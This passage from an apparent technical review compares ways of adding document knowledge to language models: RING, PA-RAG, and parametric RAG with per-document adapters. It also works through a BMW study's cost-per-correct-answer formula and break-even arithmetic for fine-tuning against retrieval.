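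RING kept old facts well as researchers added documents in batches. By 100,000 documents, the score for ordinary training had fallen from about 27% to 12%, while RING's stayed above 30%. Each batch still required more training. The recalled passage can also differ from the original, so a user can't treat it as a quotation. Xu and colleagues suggest combining RING with external checks where citations must be exact.

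### Training as a backup for failed searches

A model trained on documents it can also search can use its trained knowledge when the search fails. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) designed their method, PA-RAG, for this purpose in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*. They trained Mistral 7B on questions about two IBM technical books published in 2024, with several differently worded answers to each question. Some training examples included relevant passages and others only irrelevant ones, so the model had to learn to answer from memory as well as from the passages.

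At test time, the model received five passages from a larger collection of IBM documents. The researchers split the questions into those where at least one passage came from the right chapter and those where none did. The table shows what share of the answers for the first book a Llama model judged correct.

| | Search failed | Search succeeded | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with retrieval | 56.4% | 94.1% | 79.3% |
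| Ordinary fine-tuning, no retrieval | 81.9% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with retrieval | 79.5% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| PA-RAG | 89.8% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

These figures imply that the search failed on about 39% of questions. PA-RAG gained 33 points on those questions and 2 points on the rest, so about 13 points of its 14-point overall gain came from questions where the search failed. The same training would have added little if the search had rarely failed. Ordinary fine-tuning helped when the search failed but lowered the model's score by about 9 points when the search succeeded. The training and test questions came from the same generated set, so the scores may overstate how much of the books the model learned.

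The model memorised less when its training questions always came with passages containing the answer. In one experiment, every training question about the last two chapters came with relevant passages. When the model later had to answer without a relevant passage, its answers contained 68.1% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 75.0% for PA-RAG. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that putting source pages in front of practice questions reduced later recall.

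PA-RAG did no better than the untrained model in a small test on Wikipedia articles that Mistral had probably already learned. The extra training therefore seems worthwhile mainly for new material.

Training and retrieval don't always combine well. In Kujanpää and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B with embedding search averaged 89.2% before further training but only 75.1% after training on the original text. That training had apparently damaged the model's ability to read or follow a prompt. Models trained by prompt distillation avoided this damage and did slightly better with retrieval than without it.

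Parametric RAG combines the methods differently, by training a small LoRA adapter for each document. The training data consists of generated rewrites of the document and question-answer pairs. When a question arrives, the system searches for relevant documents, adds their adapters together and attaches the result to the model. This keeps the prompt short, but the training can't make up for a failed search, because the system would attach the wrong adapters.

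Earlier studies reported that parametric RAG beat ordinary retrieval, but they scored answers with F1, which penalises extra words. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example where a correct but detailed answer scores 0.33 and a short one scores 1. When they checked only whether the response contained the right answer, parametric RAG no longer consistently beat ordinary retrieval. Supplying both parametric RAG's adapters and the retrieved text worked best.

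Adapters alone did much worse than text on questions that required evidence from several passages, but they were less affected by irrelevant passages. Using adapters together with the text made the model more likely to follow a document that contradicted its memory, which helps only if the document is right.

### What a correct answer costs

For a business, a cheap system that often gives wrong answers can be more expensive than a costly one that is usually right. Sturm and colleagues measured this at BMW, using car manuals and internal reports about vehicle faults. They compared four models in their original form, after fine-tuning, with retrieval and with both. The expected cost of getting one correct answer is

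(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

where G is the cost of running the system once, V the cost of a person checking the answer, and H the cost of answering by hand. S is the system's accuracy, and R is the probability that the user tries again after a wrong answer instead of doing the work by hand. The researchers set V at 10 cents and H at 1 dollar.

If the user never tries again, R is zero and the cost is G + V + H(1 − S). Each percentage point of accuracy then saves one cent. For GPT-4o on the fault reports, retrieval added about 3,900 tokens to the input, which cost about 1.1 cents at the prices used. Retrieval therefore paid for itself if it raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. It was the most expensive setup to run but had the lowest cost per correct answer.

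An inaccurate system can cost more than doing the work by hand. On the fault reports, one unadapted model cost $1.43 per correct answer, compared with $1 by hand. By the formula, this can happen only if accuracy is below about 10%, because each attempt costs slightly more than 10 cents to run and check and saves a dollar only when the answer is right.

Fine-tuning did consistently worse than retrieval, but it had little training data. The researchers used about six questions for each section of the manuals and three for each fault report, far fewer than the 150 per document in prompt distillation. The BMW result is good evidence against the light fine-tuning that many companies might try first, but weaker evidence about what intensive training could achieve.

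Training becomes more attractive when a system answers many questions about documents that rarely change. Suppose training costs 500 dollars and saves 4,000 tokens of retrieved text per question. At 1 dollar per million input tokens, each question costs 0.4 cents less, so the training pays for itself after 125,000 questions. If the documents change every month and each revision needs another full training run, the system has to answer 125,000 questions a month to break even.

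Hosting a fine-tuned model can cost more than training it. At the prices in Sturm and colleagues' study, fine-tuning GPT-4o on either BMW collection would cost about $13, but hosting it costs $1.70 an hour, or about $1,240 a month. In the example above, recovering that fee would take another 310,000 questions a month. Cheaper input tokens would raise the break-even point further, so that at 10 cents per million, recovering the original $500 would take 1.25 million questions.

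Small differences in accuracy matter more than any of these savings. If a wrong answer costs a dollar to correct, a trained model that is half a percentage point less accurate than retrieval loses 0.5 cents per question, more than the 0.4 cents it saves on tokens. A system that uses both methods doesn't save those tokens, so better answers have to justify the cost of training.
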